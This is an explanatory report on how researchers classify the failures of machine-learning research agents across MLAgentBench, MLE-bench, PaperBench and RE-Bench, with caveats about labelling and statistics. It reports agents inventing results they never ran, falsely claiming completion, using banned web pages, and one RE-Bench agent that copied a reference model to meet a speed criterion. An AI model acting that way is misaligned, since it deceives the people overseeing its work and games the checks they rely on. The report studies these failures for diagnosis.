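# Failure taxonomies of machine-learning research agents

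## What a failure taxonomy of research agents is

A failure taxonomy is a set of named, defined categories for labeling what went wrong in a piece of work. The taxonomies in this report are for machine-learning research agents, which are AI systems that work for hours without human help on a research task, such as raising the accuracy of an image classifier. When an agent fails, researchers read the record of what it did and label the run with one or more categories, such as "bad plan" or "timeout". Developers hope to learn what to fix first by counting the failures in each category over many runs.

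A research agent consists of a language model, which by itself only produces text, and a scaffold (called a harness in some papers), the program that gives the model tools, memory and a control loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and the history so far. The model outputs an action, such as a shell command or an edit to a Python file, and the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the history. This repeats until the model ends the run or the run reaches a limit.

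A trajectory is the full record of one run's messages, actions, tool outputs and files. For each run, the code of *MLAgentBench*, an early benchmark for research agents, saves a main log, separate logs for the tools, a trace of the agent's interactions, snapshots of its working folder, the total time and, if the system itself broke down, an error file. A reader can see which lines of code the agent changed at a given step and what happened when it next ran them. Trajectories can be long. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 trajectories from agents working on scientific research tasks, which averaged 92.3 steps each.

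### Four benchmarks

Four benchmarks from 2023 to 2025 come up often in this work. Their scores are from models that developers have long since replaced, so the numbers are historical.

*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 13 tasks, ranging from CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, to BabyLM, a research problem about training language models on little text. A run succeeds if its final result beats the baseline in the starter code by more than 10%. The best agent, running on Claude 3 Opus, had an average success rate of 37.5%. The experimenter limits the number of actions and the time for each run. An earlier preprint of the paper, *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023), allowed 50 actions to agents running on Claude-1 but only 30 to agents running on GPT-4, because GPT-4 cost more.

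*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is larger, with 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. An agent gets the competition's description, the data and 24 hours, and must hand in a file of predictions. Grading code compares the file with the human leaderboard, and the headline score is the share of attempts good enough for at least a bronze medal (the top 10% in the biggest competitions, the top 40% in the smallest). OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with 16.9%. The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, a scaffold for Kaggle competitions, and in 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds.

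*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate a research paper from scratch, without looking at its authors' code. It uses 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and gives agents 12 hours for each. The agent must write a script that reproduces the paper's results, and the evaluators then run the script on a fresh machine. Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree, whose leaves are pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 of them across the 20 papers. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the items under it, and the score at the root is the replication score. An LLM judge, a language model that assigns scores or failure categories in place of a person, grades the leaves. The best agent's average replication score was 21.0%.

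RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) has seven open-ended research-engineering environments. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *MLRC-Bench* that six of them concern language modelling, and argued for a wider range of tasks. Most of the environments include a scoring function, so the agent can measure its progress as it works. Human experts attempted the same tasks under the same conditions, with eight hours per attempt, so their results can be compared directly with the agents' results. Agents led early, but humans overtook them when both had more time. Starace and colleagues saw the same pattern on PaperBench.

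### Why the score is not enough

GPT-4o with the AIDE scaffold won a medal in 8.7% of its attempts on MLE-bench. The other 91.3% all count as failures, but they failed at different stages. By subtraction from the figures that Chan and colleagues give, about 29% of all attempts produced no submission, 16% produced a file that the grader rejected, about 40% produced a valid file that did no better than the median human, and about 6% beat the median but missed a medal. Fei and colleagues point out that scores can be used to rank systems but not to diagnose them, and even this breakdown doesn't show why the attempts failed. An agent with no submission might have filled the machine's memory, given up after ten minutes, or spent the whole day on one bug.

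The trajectory holds much more of the answer, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, notes that even a complete record can support several causal explanations. A taxonomy gives people a consistent way to choose among them.

### How researchers build one

Most teams borrow from grounded theory, a method that draws categories from the material instead of a checklist written beforehand. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps clearly, though its 170 failed runs came from areas such as customer service, cloud maintenance and web tasks, not machine-learning research. Three annotators read runs step by step and wrote a short note at every failure, including those from which the agent later recovered. They merged similar notes into categories and kept reading until new runs brought no new kinds of failure. Then they froze the definitions,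 labelled the remaining runs and relabelled the earlier ones, ending up with nine categories. The labelling took 62.5 hours, at 20 to 24 minutes a run.

Fei and colleagues did much the same for research agents and identified 45 failure patterns. In each of five rounds, three experts independently labelled the same 50 trajectories, compared their labels and revised the definitions.

The number of runs a team needs to read depends on how fine its categories are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested this on 3,211 failed runs by groups of language models working together. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category but only 80.8% of the finest ones, and it took 2,000 runs to reach 99.2%. The test probably overstates what small samples reveal, because it counts a category as found once a single run with that label turns up, whereas a reader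 who had never met the category might not think to name it from one case.

Two teams can follow this procedure carefully, on the same runs, and still publish different tables, because several decisions come before the counting.

Taxonomies differ in how many labels a run can have. Barke and colleagues assign exactly one, at the step that made failure inevitable, and *AgentAtlas* (2026) follows the same rule. Fei and colleagues record every pattern they find, which gives 12,712 labels over 800 runs, or about 16 per run. With one label per run, the categories' shares add up to 100%, so one share can grow only if another shrinks. With several labels per run, a category can appear in most runs even if it caused few of them to fail.

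A failure's symptom differs from its root cause. The symptom is the failure a reader sees, often in the last lines of the log. The root cause is the earliest error without which the later failure would not have happened. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that one wrong step can set off a cascade of errors, so the two may be many steps apart. Barke and colleagues look for the earliest failure from which the agent never recovers. *DeFA* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which is whether correcting a step and letting the run continue from there would have turned failure into success. In its example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses the table to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count comes out at step 19. *DeFA* attributes the failure to step 16 rather than step 19. An LLM judge makes this attribution by reading the record and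 estimating what would have happened, without rerunning the agents from step 16.

Teams also differ on whether to label only failed runs, as Barke and colleagues did, or successful ones too. Labeling only failures hides how often the same errors occur in runs that succeed. Among the agents in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which search for and combine information, 36.9% of successful runs contained errors. The most frequent error, a gap in the evidence, was less likely to accompany failure than several rarer errors were. Someone who read only the failed runs would have seen that error often and could easily have overestimated how much it contributed to failure.

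The last decision is who does the labelling. In their 2023 preprint, Huang and colleagues considered using GPT-3.5, judged it too unreliable and read the runs themselves. Three years later, language models do much of this work. For *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), OpenAI's Codex wrote a structured analysis of every failed task. It was told not to open the full transcript because that would have cost too much. Fei and colleagues let their judge open the agent's files and run its code, and it agreed with human experts better than a judge that saw only the transcript. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. A judge needs to see the code to catch a report that describes an experiment the code never ran.

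### Six categories and five stages

Every team has its own names, and they overlap badly. Six categories are enough to compare most of the studies:

| Category | Definition | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated result | The agent reports a result although no run produced it | Misreading a real output |
| Bad plan | The agent chooses an approach that could not bring progress even if it carried the approach out correctly | A sound approach with faulty code |
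| Unrecovered bug | The agent meets a coding error and never repairs it | A bug that the agent does fix, however long that takes |
| Timeout | A run or command ends because it reaches its time limit | A slow run that still finishes |
| Resource exhaustion | Memory, disk, GPU or context length (the amount of text the model can take in at once) runs out and stops or cripples the run | Running out of time |
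| Premature termination | The agent ends its run although time remains and the task is unfinished | A crash that ends the run |

These six categories only loosely match those in any one study. Huang and colleagues had a "hallucination" category that also covered agents claiming to know things they had never looked up, and a "token length" category that is one kind of resource exhaustion. The six also differ in how much judgement they require. A short program can find most timeouts by searching the logs, but to label a plan as bad, a person has to decide what would have happened if the agent had carried it out well. In one example of a bad plan from the 2023 preprint, an agent drops some features of the data before checking whether they help with prediction.

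A category names the kind of failure, and a stage is the part of the work where it appears. This report uses five stages: planning, coding and debugging, running experiments, interpreting and reporting, and checking and stopping. Fei and colleagues use six, with separate stages for searching the literature and for writing, plus a group for failures that spread across stages. They also sort the same patterns by underlying cause, since failures at different stages can share one.

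### One run, four labels

In a hypothetical run, an agent has eight hours and one GPU to improve an image classifier whose starter code reaches 61% accuracy. It discards the starter network and begins training a much larger one from scratch. One pass through the training data takes 50 minutes, so there is time for at most nine passes, and large networks usually need many more. At the end of the first pass, the evaluation code crashes because two arrays have different shapes. The agent edits the code and starts again. Since the crash comes only at the end of a pass, testing each fix takes most of another hour. After the seventh crash, the agent starts an eighth pass, which is still running when the eight hours end. The scaffold kills the process and prompts the agent for a final report. The agent writes that the new network reaches 74% accuracy, although no evaluation ever finished. The grader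 finds no usable model and records no improvement.

A labeller looking for the root cause will probably call this a planning failure, because even with the bug fixed at once, nine passes would not have beaten the starter code. A modest change to the original network might well have.

But another labeller following the same rule might think nine passes could have been enough. To that labeller, the plan was ambitious but not an error, so the earliest error is the one in the evaluation code, and the label is "unrecovered bug", at the coding and debugging stage. The two labellers agree about everything in the trajectory but choose different labels because they disagree about how large networks train.

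A third labeller, who counts how runs end, records a timeout while running experiments. This label explains little, since the time limit is only where the trouble surfaced, but it is the one label nobody could dispute. A fourth, who cares whether people can trust what agents report, chooses hallucinated result, at the interpreting and reporting stage. There is a good argument for this label too. The plan, the bug and the time limit explain why the agent had no number to report, but not why it made one up instead of reporting that the experiment did not finish.

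If the scheme permits only one label, "bad plan" is probably the most useful to a developer, but it also depends most on the labeller's opinion. Recording all four avoids the choice, but the record no longer shows which failure mattered most.

Real annotators disagree in this way. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts, hired after interviews and trial annotations, marked the steps that caused failure in runs by groups of cooperating agents. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of what a correct run would have looked like. So given a hundred runs like the invented one, one team could honestly report that planning caused every failure, and another that debugging did.

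## MLAgentBench: failures labelled by hand and counted

For the October 2023 preprint of MLAgentBench, Huang and colleagues read their agents' runs on one task, CIFAR-10, and sorted most of them into five categories: hallucination, debugging, token length, bad plan and success. Claude-1 got stuck in debugging in 40% of its runs and hallucinated in 20%. GPT-4 mostly avoided both problems and tended to fail because of bad plans.

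Huang and colleagues had people do the labelling because they didn't trust a language model with it. They don't report how many people read the runs or how often two readers agreed. They found that studying the process helped them develop the agent more than a single score did.

### The task

The agent is given a training script and must improve the model's performance by more than 10%. It may train for at most ten epochs (passes through the training data) and must save its predictions for the test images in a file. The provided script trains a small network, with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, for five epochs.

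Before each action, the agent comments on the last output, updates a research plan, marks each new statement as guessed or confirmed, and explains what it will do next. According to the prompt, a performance number counts as confirmed only once the agent has run the code and seen the output. This format makes labelling easier because the agent's claims appear next to what the code printed.

Huang and colleagues print one successful Claude-1 run at length. The agent first runs the script unchanged and gets 52.53% accuracy. It then raises the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network's weights, from 0.1 to 0.3. Accuracy falls to 9.99%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Next it tries dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and gets 49.34%. Finally it adds more filters to the convolutional layers, reaches 64.31%, saves the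 predictions and submits. The run counts as a success even though two of the agent's three ideas lowered accuracy. The labels describe whole runs, so the counts don't include bad ideas that the agent tests and drops.

### The five categories

**Hallucination** means that the agent claims to know something it doesn't, or makes up a result. Typically, it edits the training script and reports better performance without running the edited version. In other runs, it claims to have learned a lot from inspecting the training file without having inspected it.

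In a different example from the preprint, the agent's plan lists the baseline accuracy as 51.80%. Two items later, the agent records that it raised the learning rate, trained for ten epochs and reached 26.35%, "which improves over baseline by 10%", although accuracy had roughly halved. It then marks the claim as confirmed, on the grounds that it had run the script and seen the output. Huang and colleagues object only to the comparison. If the 26.35% figure is real, the agent misread a result rather than inventing one, possibly by copying the 10% target from the prompt into the place where the outcome should go.

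So the 20% covers at least three behaviours, and there is no breakdown. This matters for fixing the problem because a program could catch many invented results by checking whether the edited script ever ran, but that check would miss the 26.35% claim.

**Debugging** means that the agent fails to repair its own change to the code. Most of these bugs were ordinary, such as mismatched array shapes, wrong variable names and bad indentation. But an appendix to the preprint describes the 40% more fully, as runs in which the agent plans too complex an edit and then gets stuck debugging it. If this is literally true, the root cause of every one of those failures was an overambitious plan. That would make the contrast between Claude-1, which failed at debugging, and GPT-4, which failed at planning, much weaker, because Claude-1's crashes may also have come from bad planning.

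**Token length** means that the prompt exceeded the model's context length and the run failed. The scaffold builds the prompt, so these failures are due at least as much to the scaffold as to the model.

**Bad plan** means the agent fails to make a plan that brings direct progress. Most bad plans came in the first few steps, and agents had trouble recovering from them. The preprint's example, dropping features too early, seems to fit a tabular-data task, such as predicting house prices, better than image classification, so it may not come from the counted runs.

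**Success** means that the agent "knowingly completes the task given and declares a final answer". The benchmark's success rate only compares the result at the last step with the baseline, so it would also count an agent that beats the baseline by enough and then uses up its actions without noticing. The hand-labelled success figure can therefore differ from the success rate on the same runs.

Some failures in the preprint fit none of the five. Agents had an action called Reflection for thinking about the work so far, and some tended to keep reflecting without doing anything else. In a Kaggle task on the progression of Parkinson's disease, an agent reported that a score had improved from 61.40 to 76.16. The score was SMAPE, a measure of error, so the model had become worse. Huang and colleagues attributed this to the task description, which needs to make clear what the evaluation measures.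 They blamed the agent, however, for the very similar mistake with 26.35%, where an agent also reported a worse result as a better one. The distinction is defensible because higher accuracy is obviously better, but SMAPE is a standard metric, and another labeller could reasonably have expected the agent to know that a lower score is better.

### How much the percentages can bear

Huang and colleagues don't give the number of runs behind the 40% and the 20%. They ran each Claude-1 agent 25 times and each GPT-4 agent eight times, so the most likely reading is that 10 of 25 Claude-1 runs got stuck in debugging and 5 of 25 hallucinated. Both percentages give whole numbers of runs out of 25, but this is weak support because the same is true of any total divisible by five. Each model ran both with and without a long-term memory file, and the percentages could describe one version or pool the two.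 The labellers also categorised only "most runs", so the total could be smaller than 25.

Suppose it is 25. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion from a small sample. For a share p of n runs, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 10 of 25 runs, the interval for debugging goes from about 23% to 59%. With 5 of 25, the interval for hallucination goes from about 9% to 39%. The two overlap a good deal, so the data only weakly support the claim that Claude-1 got stuck more often than it hallucinated. If the percentages pool 50 runs, the interval for debugging narrows to about 28% to 54%, which is still wide.

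The GPT-4 figures are even less reliable, because there are only eight runs and each one changes a percentage by 12.5 points. Even if none of the eight contained a hallucination, the confidence interval would reach 32%, well above Claude-1's 20%.

If the labels were assigned at random among all 33 runs, all ten debugging labels would fall on Claude-1 runs about 3.5% of the time, and all five hallucination labels about 22% of the time. So if no GPT-4 run fell into either category, there is fair evidence that GPT-4 got stuck in debugging less often than Claude-1, but hardly any that it hallucinated less. GPT-4 also had a lower limit on actions, which gave it fewer chances to break its code but also less time to repair it, so it's hard to know in which direction this affected the result.

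These calculations account only for sampling error. They assume that every label is right, and they apply to one task. CIFAR-10 was among the easier tasks for a 2023 model because the dataset is old and well studied and the starter code works. For four of the other tasks, including house prices, the starter code doesn't run by itself and the agent has to write much more. In two further tasks, the agent had to build a working research tool, one to review literature and one to generate bibliography entries. No run completed either, though a few came close, with only minor bugs left. An agent that has to write more code will probably get stuck on it more often, so debugging could well account for a larger share on those tasks, but the preprint has no counts for them.

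The version that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 tested seven models instead of two, adding Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Mixtral. Success rates ranged from 100% on some well-established datasets to 0% on recent Kaggle challenges. The 2023 percentages describe only Claude-1 and GPT-4, and there is no reason to expect the same mix of failures from the five newer models.

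The abstracts of both versions list long-term planning and hallucination as key challenges. Neither mentions debugging, though debugging failures were twice as common as hallucination in the Claude-1 runs. Huang and colleagues may have thought better models would solve the problem, as GPT-4 seemed to, or they may have seen the bugs as a result of poor planning, as their appendix suggests.

### A second reading of the same agent

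Two years later, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *AttackPilot*, used the MLAgentBench agent for a different task, testing whether trained models leak private information, for example about their training data. They read its traces and found four common types of error: bad plans, hallucinations, inability to follow instructions and loss of task context. The first two also appear among the original MLAgentBench labels.

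The taxonomy has no debugging category, although the agent did get stuck debugging. Wu and colleagues classified those runs by what they thought had caused the trouble. In one example, the instructions tell the agent to write parameter values into a script as defaults, but the agent instead passes them when it asks the scaffold to run the script. The scaffold doesn't support that, so it treats the parameters as part of the file name and reports that no such file exists. The agent gets the same error repeatedly. Wu and colleagues correctly call this a failure to follow instructions, but the misleading error message probably contributed. In another example, the agent notices that some required values are missing and fills them in, but a few steps later they are missing again. Wu and colleagues call this lost context.

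Their "bad plan" category is broader than the 2023 one. It includes an agent that chose the wrong dataset, one that overloaded its memory by reading every starter script at the outset, and one that submitted its final answer before running any tests. In the last case, which this report would call premature termination, the agent listed the possible tests in its answer and said it would now prepare for them.

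Wu and colleagues also split hallucination into three kinds:

- **Invented actions.** The agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, such as "Change Directory" or "Review Code". This appeared only with some models, including Mixtral and Llama 3.1.
- **Invented inputs.** The agent calls a real tool but makes up what it passes in. One agent gave the location of a dataset as "path/to/shadow_dataset", the kind of placeholder that programmers write in documentation.
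- **Invented performance values.** The agent reports a score that no run produced. Wu and colleagues found that this happens when the evaluation results are missing from the model's context, so that the agent has no real number to look up.

Only invented performance values match the definition of a hallucinated result. Made-up tools and file paths matter less for whether a reader can trust the final report, because they usually cause an error straight away, but they can still ruin a run. The MLAgentBench agent sometimes found the right path by searching its folders, but at other times it got stuck debugging and kept putting the made-up values back in.

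The 2023 and 2025 schemes divide the same behaviour into different categories. The table shows the label each behaviour would probably receive under each scheme.

| Behaviour | 2023 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a gain from a script it never ran | Hallucination | Hallucination (invented performance value) |
| Calls a real 26.35% an improvement on 51.80% | Hallucination | None of the three kinds of hallucination |
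| Makes up a file path and never gets past the crash | Debugging | Hallucination (invented input) |
| Repairs an error, loses the repair and starts over | Debugging | Loss of task context |
| Submits before doing any of the work | Bad plan | Bad plan |

The third row makes the 2023 figures harder to interpret. Some of the runs that Huang and colleagues counted as debugging may have begun with a made-up variable name or file path, which would be a hallucination under the later scheme. It's impossible to tell how many, because Wu and colleagues give no counts for their categories. They also used a different task and mostly a newer model, GPT-4o, so even exact counts wouldn't apply to the Claude-1 runs.

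### Debugging in newer agents

GPT-4's eight runs were weak evidence that stronger models stop getting stuck on their own bugs, but later work suggests the same. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a project that trains research agents in automatically generated environments, sorts the failures that end a run into six classes. Models without this training mostly fell into editing loops, making useless changes to the code until they reached their limit. Frontier models avoided these loops and often failed by scoring below the baseline. Errors that an agent had failed to debug made up a small fraction of failures.

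The classes don't exactly match those of 2023. An agent in an editing loop might be trying to fix a crash, which Huang and colleagues would have called debugging, or it might be making changes to working code that don't improve the score. Scoring below the baseline is a result that a program can read from the final score, not a cause of failure. *ML-AutoResearch* attributes it to frontier models lacking the exploratory creativity to design strong solutions. That may be right, but a bug that never causes a crash, or a good design with too little training, would produce the same low score.

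## MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench: failures described from transcripts

The MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench papers also describe failures found by reading agents' trajectories, but unlike Huang and colleagues they give few counts, mostly saying that agents did something "often", "frequently" or "rarely". Their descriptions overlap a good deal. Agents stopped long before their time ran out, submitted work they hadn't checked, misjudged what the machine could handle, and kept going with approaches that weren't working.

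### Who read what

Chan and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold on MLE-bench. They ran o1-preview, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE, and GPT-4o with both the MLAgentBench agent and OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold. Each combination attempted all 75 competitions at least three times, and two did so many more times, for a total of 4,800 runs of up to 24 hours each. On average, o1-preview produced about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per run. That is too much text for anyone to read closely across all the runs, but Chan and colleagues don't say how many trajectories they analysed or how they chose them.

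MLE-bench reviewed its medal-winning runs more systematically than its failures. It used GPT-4o mini to check all the winning runs for cheating, such as writing predictions by hand instead of training a model to make them. GPT-4o mini flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's winning submissions for this, but human reviewers decided that every flag was a false alarm.

Starace and colleagues ran GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each of PaperBench's 20 papers. They read "several" logs to understand the results. The only failure they checked for in all 646 of their runs, including some with other set-ups, was the use of banned web pages such as the paper authors' own code. This failure has an exact count because a program could search the logs for the banned addresses, and people then reviewed the matches. Ten runs broke the rule, six by Gemini 2.0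 Flash, three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o.

METR, the nonprofit that built RE-Bench, used it to test o1-preview and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE and METR's own scaffold, Modular. Neev Parikh, one of the benchmark's developers, described the agents' failures in a podcast interview, *Can AIs do AI R&D?* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2024). Interview remarks are weaker evidence than a written analysis, and Parikh presented some of his as impressions. But METR published the agents' transcripts, so other people can check his remarks against them.

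### Failures fixed before the results

Chan et al. (MLE-bench) and Starace et al. (PaperBench) repaired their scaffolds before running the main experiments, so the failures they report are those that remained after the repairs. On MLE-bench, the MLAgentBench agent often filled its context by opening files thousands of lines long. Chan et al. changed its tools to truncate long file listings, file contents and summaries. They also gave the agent full error messages to help it debug and reworded the description of its "Final Answer" action to discourage it from stopping early.

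The "token length" failures that Huang and colleagues reported came from the same agent. Chan and colleagues addressed the problem without changing the model, but they don't say how often it occurred before or after the fix.

AIDE needed different repairs. Chan and colleagues changed its prompts, which hadn't put enough emphasis on the submission file, and made it treat any solution that produced no such file as buggy. For OpenHands, they adjusted only its access to the machine, not its tools or behaviour. Because one scaffold got help that another didn't, their failure rates are hard to compare.

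Chan and colleagues tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the service that runs it kept blocking its outputs as possible recitation of existing text. They left the model out, so this failure doesn't appear in any score.

Starace and colleagues saw several more failures in trial runs on a few of the PaperBench papers. Some models described a plan for replicating the paper but never wrote any code. Reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, tended to attempt the whole task in one response, putting several pieces of code in a single message to the "submit" tool. Models also didn't try to read the whole paper, and they often ended their runs very quickly. Starace and colleagues adjusted the prompt, added a tool for reading long files page by page, and turned "submit" into an "end task" tool for agents that had completely finished. Most models still ended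 their runs too soon.

### Stopping early

With OpenHands and the MLAgentBench agent, GPT-4o tended to end its MLE-bench runs early, sometimes within the first few minutes, despite instructions to keep improving its score for the full 24 hours. It couldn't stop early with AIDE, which keeps prompting the model for improvements until time runs out or it has produced 500 candidate solutions. Premature termination therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a count of early stops by GPT-4o would mean little without the scaffold's name.

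An agent that stops after a few minutes may still have submitted something. In the figures from Chan and colleagues, the MLAgentBench agent submitted a file in 65.6% of its runs, close to the 70.7% for GPT-4o with AIDE, but it won medals less than a tenth as often. Early stopping probably led to worse submissions more often than to missing ones, though the two scaffolds differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

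On PaperBench, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early. Starace and colleagues report in their main results that the models claimed either to have replicated the whole paper or to have hit a problem they couldn't solve. They add in an appendix that the models mostly justified stopping by claiming they had been asked for only a partial reproduction.

These reasons point to different root causes. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished has misjudged its own work. One that gives up may have hit a bug it couldn't fix, and one that thinks it only had to do part of the job has misread its instructions. All three would get the label "premature termination". Starace and colleagues don't break the cases down, so it's impossible to know which reason was most common. The reason a model gives for stopping also may not be the actual cause.

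Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the exception, also had the highest score, 21.0% against 13.2% for o1. Its persistence may explain the lead. There is some support for this, since o1 scored higher than Claude once Starace and colleagues changed the prompts and removed the option to stop.

PaperBench concludes that the models it tested could write multi-step plans but failed to carry them out. If so, a labeller who read only an agent's plan would miss the failure.

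### Unchecked submissions

MLE-bench agents can check as often as they like whether their prediction file is valid. The checking tool returns an error message if the file is invalid, but it doesn't reveal the score. Every agent still submitted many invalid files. The first two columns below come from Chan and colleagues, and the third is calculated from them.

| Agent | Runs with a submission | Runs with a valid submission | Share of submissions that were invalid |
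|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, AIDE | 98.4% | 82.8% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, AIDE | 70.7% | 54.9% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIDE | 68.9% | 51.1% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, AIDE | 46.3% | 27.3% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, MLAgentBench agent | 65.6% | 44.3% | 32% |
| GPT-4o, OpenHands | 59.1% | 52.0% | 12% |

These counts record an outcome but not its cause. The scaffold clearly matters, since GPT-4o's share of invalid submissions ranges from 12% to 32% across scaffolds. The model matters too. Although o1-preview nearly always submitted something, about one in six of its files was invalid.

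Chan and colleagues found from the trajectories that agents didn't always use the checking tool, even though the prompt encouraged them to. That explains some of the invalid files, but it's unclear how many. Other agents may have run the check, seen the error and failed to fix it. If most agents skipped the check, a developer could have the scaffold run it automatically. That wouldn't help much if most had already run it and couldn't repair the file.

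An agent can also submit a valid file that isn't its best. In one long experiment, GPT-4o with AIDE sometimes had fewer medals later in the run than earlier. Chan and colleagues attribute this to AIDE's imperfect method for picking its best attempt, which could replace a medal-winning solution with a worse one. A labeller who saw only the final file would probably conclude that the model had never found a good approach.

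### Code that hardly ran

PaperBench's rubrics give some idea of where the work broke down, because Starace and colleagues report an average score for each of three types of requirement. The first is that the agent has written correct code for some part of the paper. The second is that this part runs when the graders execute the agent's reproduction script, and the third is that the output matches the paper's results.

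| | Correct code | Runs as required | Results match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1 | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Best of three human attempts (three papers only) | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Starace and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were good at writing a lot of code but bad at integrating it, testing it and getting it to run. That is probably right, but the scores don't distinguish between several possible causes. A submission without a reproduction script automatically gets zero for the second and third types, however good its code is. A submission whose script crashes on the first line or leaves out most of the experiments gets much the same score.

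Starace and colleagues add in a footnote that the agents' scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average, though they were allowed 12 hours. At most about 9% of the scripts (5.5 divided by 60) can have run for an hour or more, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 5.5 minutes. By the same reasoning, fewer than 1% can have come close to 12 hours.

Replicating one of these papers takes a human expert at least several days, and many of the papers involve training models. With an average running time of 5.5 minutes, it's hard to believe that more than a few of the scripts repeated a paper's experiments in full. The average isn't enough to tell what they did instead. Some may have crashed early, and others may have trained tiny models on a fraction of the data or run only the experiment that needed the least compute. A short running time isn't in itself a failure, because some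 experiments are quick and good code can be efficient. Without running times for scripts written by people, there is also no baseline for the average.

### Time, memory and GPUs

With all three scaffolds, the MLE-bench agents planned badly for the machine's limits. They ran commands that overloaded its memory or disk, so the system killed the process and the run ended early. This happened even though each machine had 440 GB of memory and about 4 TB of disk space. Chan and colleagues did, however, limit OpenHands to 100 GiB of the memory.

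This is resource exhaustion, but a labeller who looks only at how long each run lasted could easily mistake it for premature termination. A run can end after 20 minutes because it filled the memory or because the agent declared itself finished.

The agents also rarely wrote anything about how long their code would take, even though Chan and colleagues told each agent the total time, the hardware and any time limit on single commands, and reminded it after each turn how much time was left. AIDE let a single command run for up to nine hours, so one badly judged training job could use up more than a third of its 24 hours.

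The agents may have considered running time without mentioning it. An agent might choose a small model because it is short of time and never write down why. The killed processes are better evidence of bad planning, since those agents had been told how much memory they had. The logs of some runs in which GPT-4o had a second GPU are also better evidence, because Chan and colleagues read several of them and found no attempt to use the extra GPU.

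Starace and colleagues likewise found that none of their agents worked out a good strategy for the limited time. They also saw o3-mini struggle with its tools, but they give no examples. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that agents on RE-Bench often left much of their GPU capacity unused. He suggested giving them a tool for launching jobs and managing the GPUs, which would place part of the problem in the scaffolding.

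### Getting stuck on the first approach

On RE-Bench, an agent scores 0 if it does no better than the starting solution and 1 if it matches the task author's solution, which typically took several days. In one task, the agent must speed up a piece of low-level GPU code. In another, it must build a language model without using division or exponentiation, so standard recipes don't work.

According to Parikh, agents would write a first solution within about three minutes, run it, and make some progress within 15. Later they often got stuck retrying their initial approach. He thought they were weakest at keeping up a coherent series of actions over a long time.

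Parikh doubted that lack of memory was the main problem, though an agent that can't see its earlier attempts may repeat them. METR's scaffold shortened long outputs in the prompt but saved the full versions in files, and he couldn't recall an agent ever opening one. Agents didn't look things up on the internet either, and the relevant papers METR tried supplying didn't seem to help much.

Judging by their scores, the agents also seem to have gained little from long runs. An agent did much better with 16 separate half-hour runs, keeping only the best result, than with one eight-hour run, even though it started each half-hour run from nothing and couldn't use what it had learned in earlier ones.

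This comparison slightly favors the short runs, because picking the best of 16 results would help even if every agent worked sensibly. If a half-hour run has a 10% chance of finding a good solution, the chance that at least one of 16 such runs finds one is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. So the result shows that the remaining seven and a half hours of a long run helped less than 15 fresh starts, not that agents got worse as they went on. The long runs still made poor use of the extra time, since an agent that can see its score could also abandon a bad idea and start again by itself.

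Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with half-hour runs in Modular, and o1-preview did best with two-hour runs in AIDE. o1-preview seemed to Parikh more inclined to answer questions than to act as an agent, but he described this impression as "mostly vibes", and the model might have behaved differently in another scaffold.

One RE-Bench failure fits none of the six common categories. An agent asked to shorten a training script's running time skipped the training altogether. It modified the reference model and copied it over as the output, which met the task's formal criteria with zero training time. The result wasn't hallucinated, because the run did produce the file, and the plan wasn't a bad way to raise the score. METR hadn't prompted the agent to cheat and didn't expect it to. A search for only crashes and weak results would have missed this run.

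### Comparison with human experts

METR recruited RE-Bench's human experts from graduate programmes, its own job applicants and its staff's professional contacts, and gave them tasks that suited their experience. Most did only one task. They scored very little in the first two hours, when they were reading the code and researching the problem, and then improved quickly. Over eight hours, the agents scored between about the 10th and 40th percentiles of the experts. On the GPU code task, however, o1-preview found a better solution than any of the experts.

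The human scores suggest that the agents' habits of skipping the research and gaining little from the later hours are not typical of experts. But METR has only the experts' scores and some notes on their ideas, with no recording of their work, so nobody can check how often they left GPUs idle or tried a failed idea again. These two failures may be peculiar to agents, or they may just be easier to see in agents because every step is recorded.

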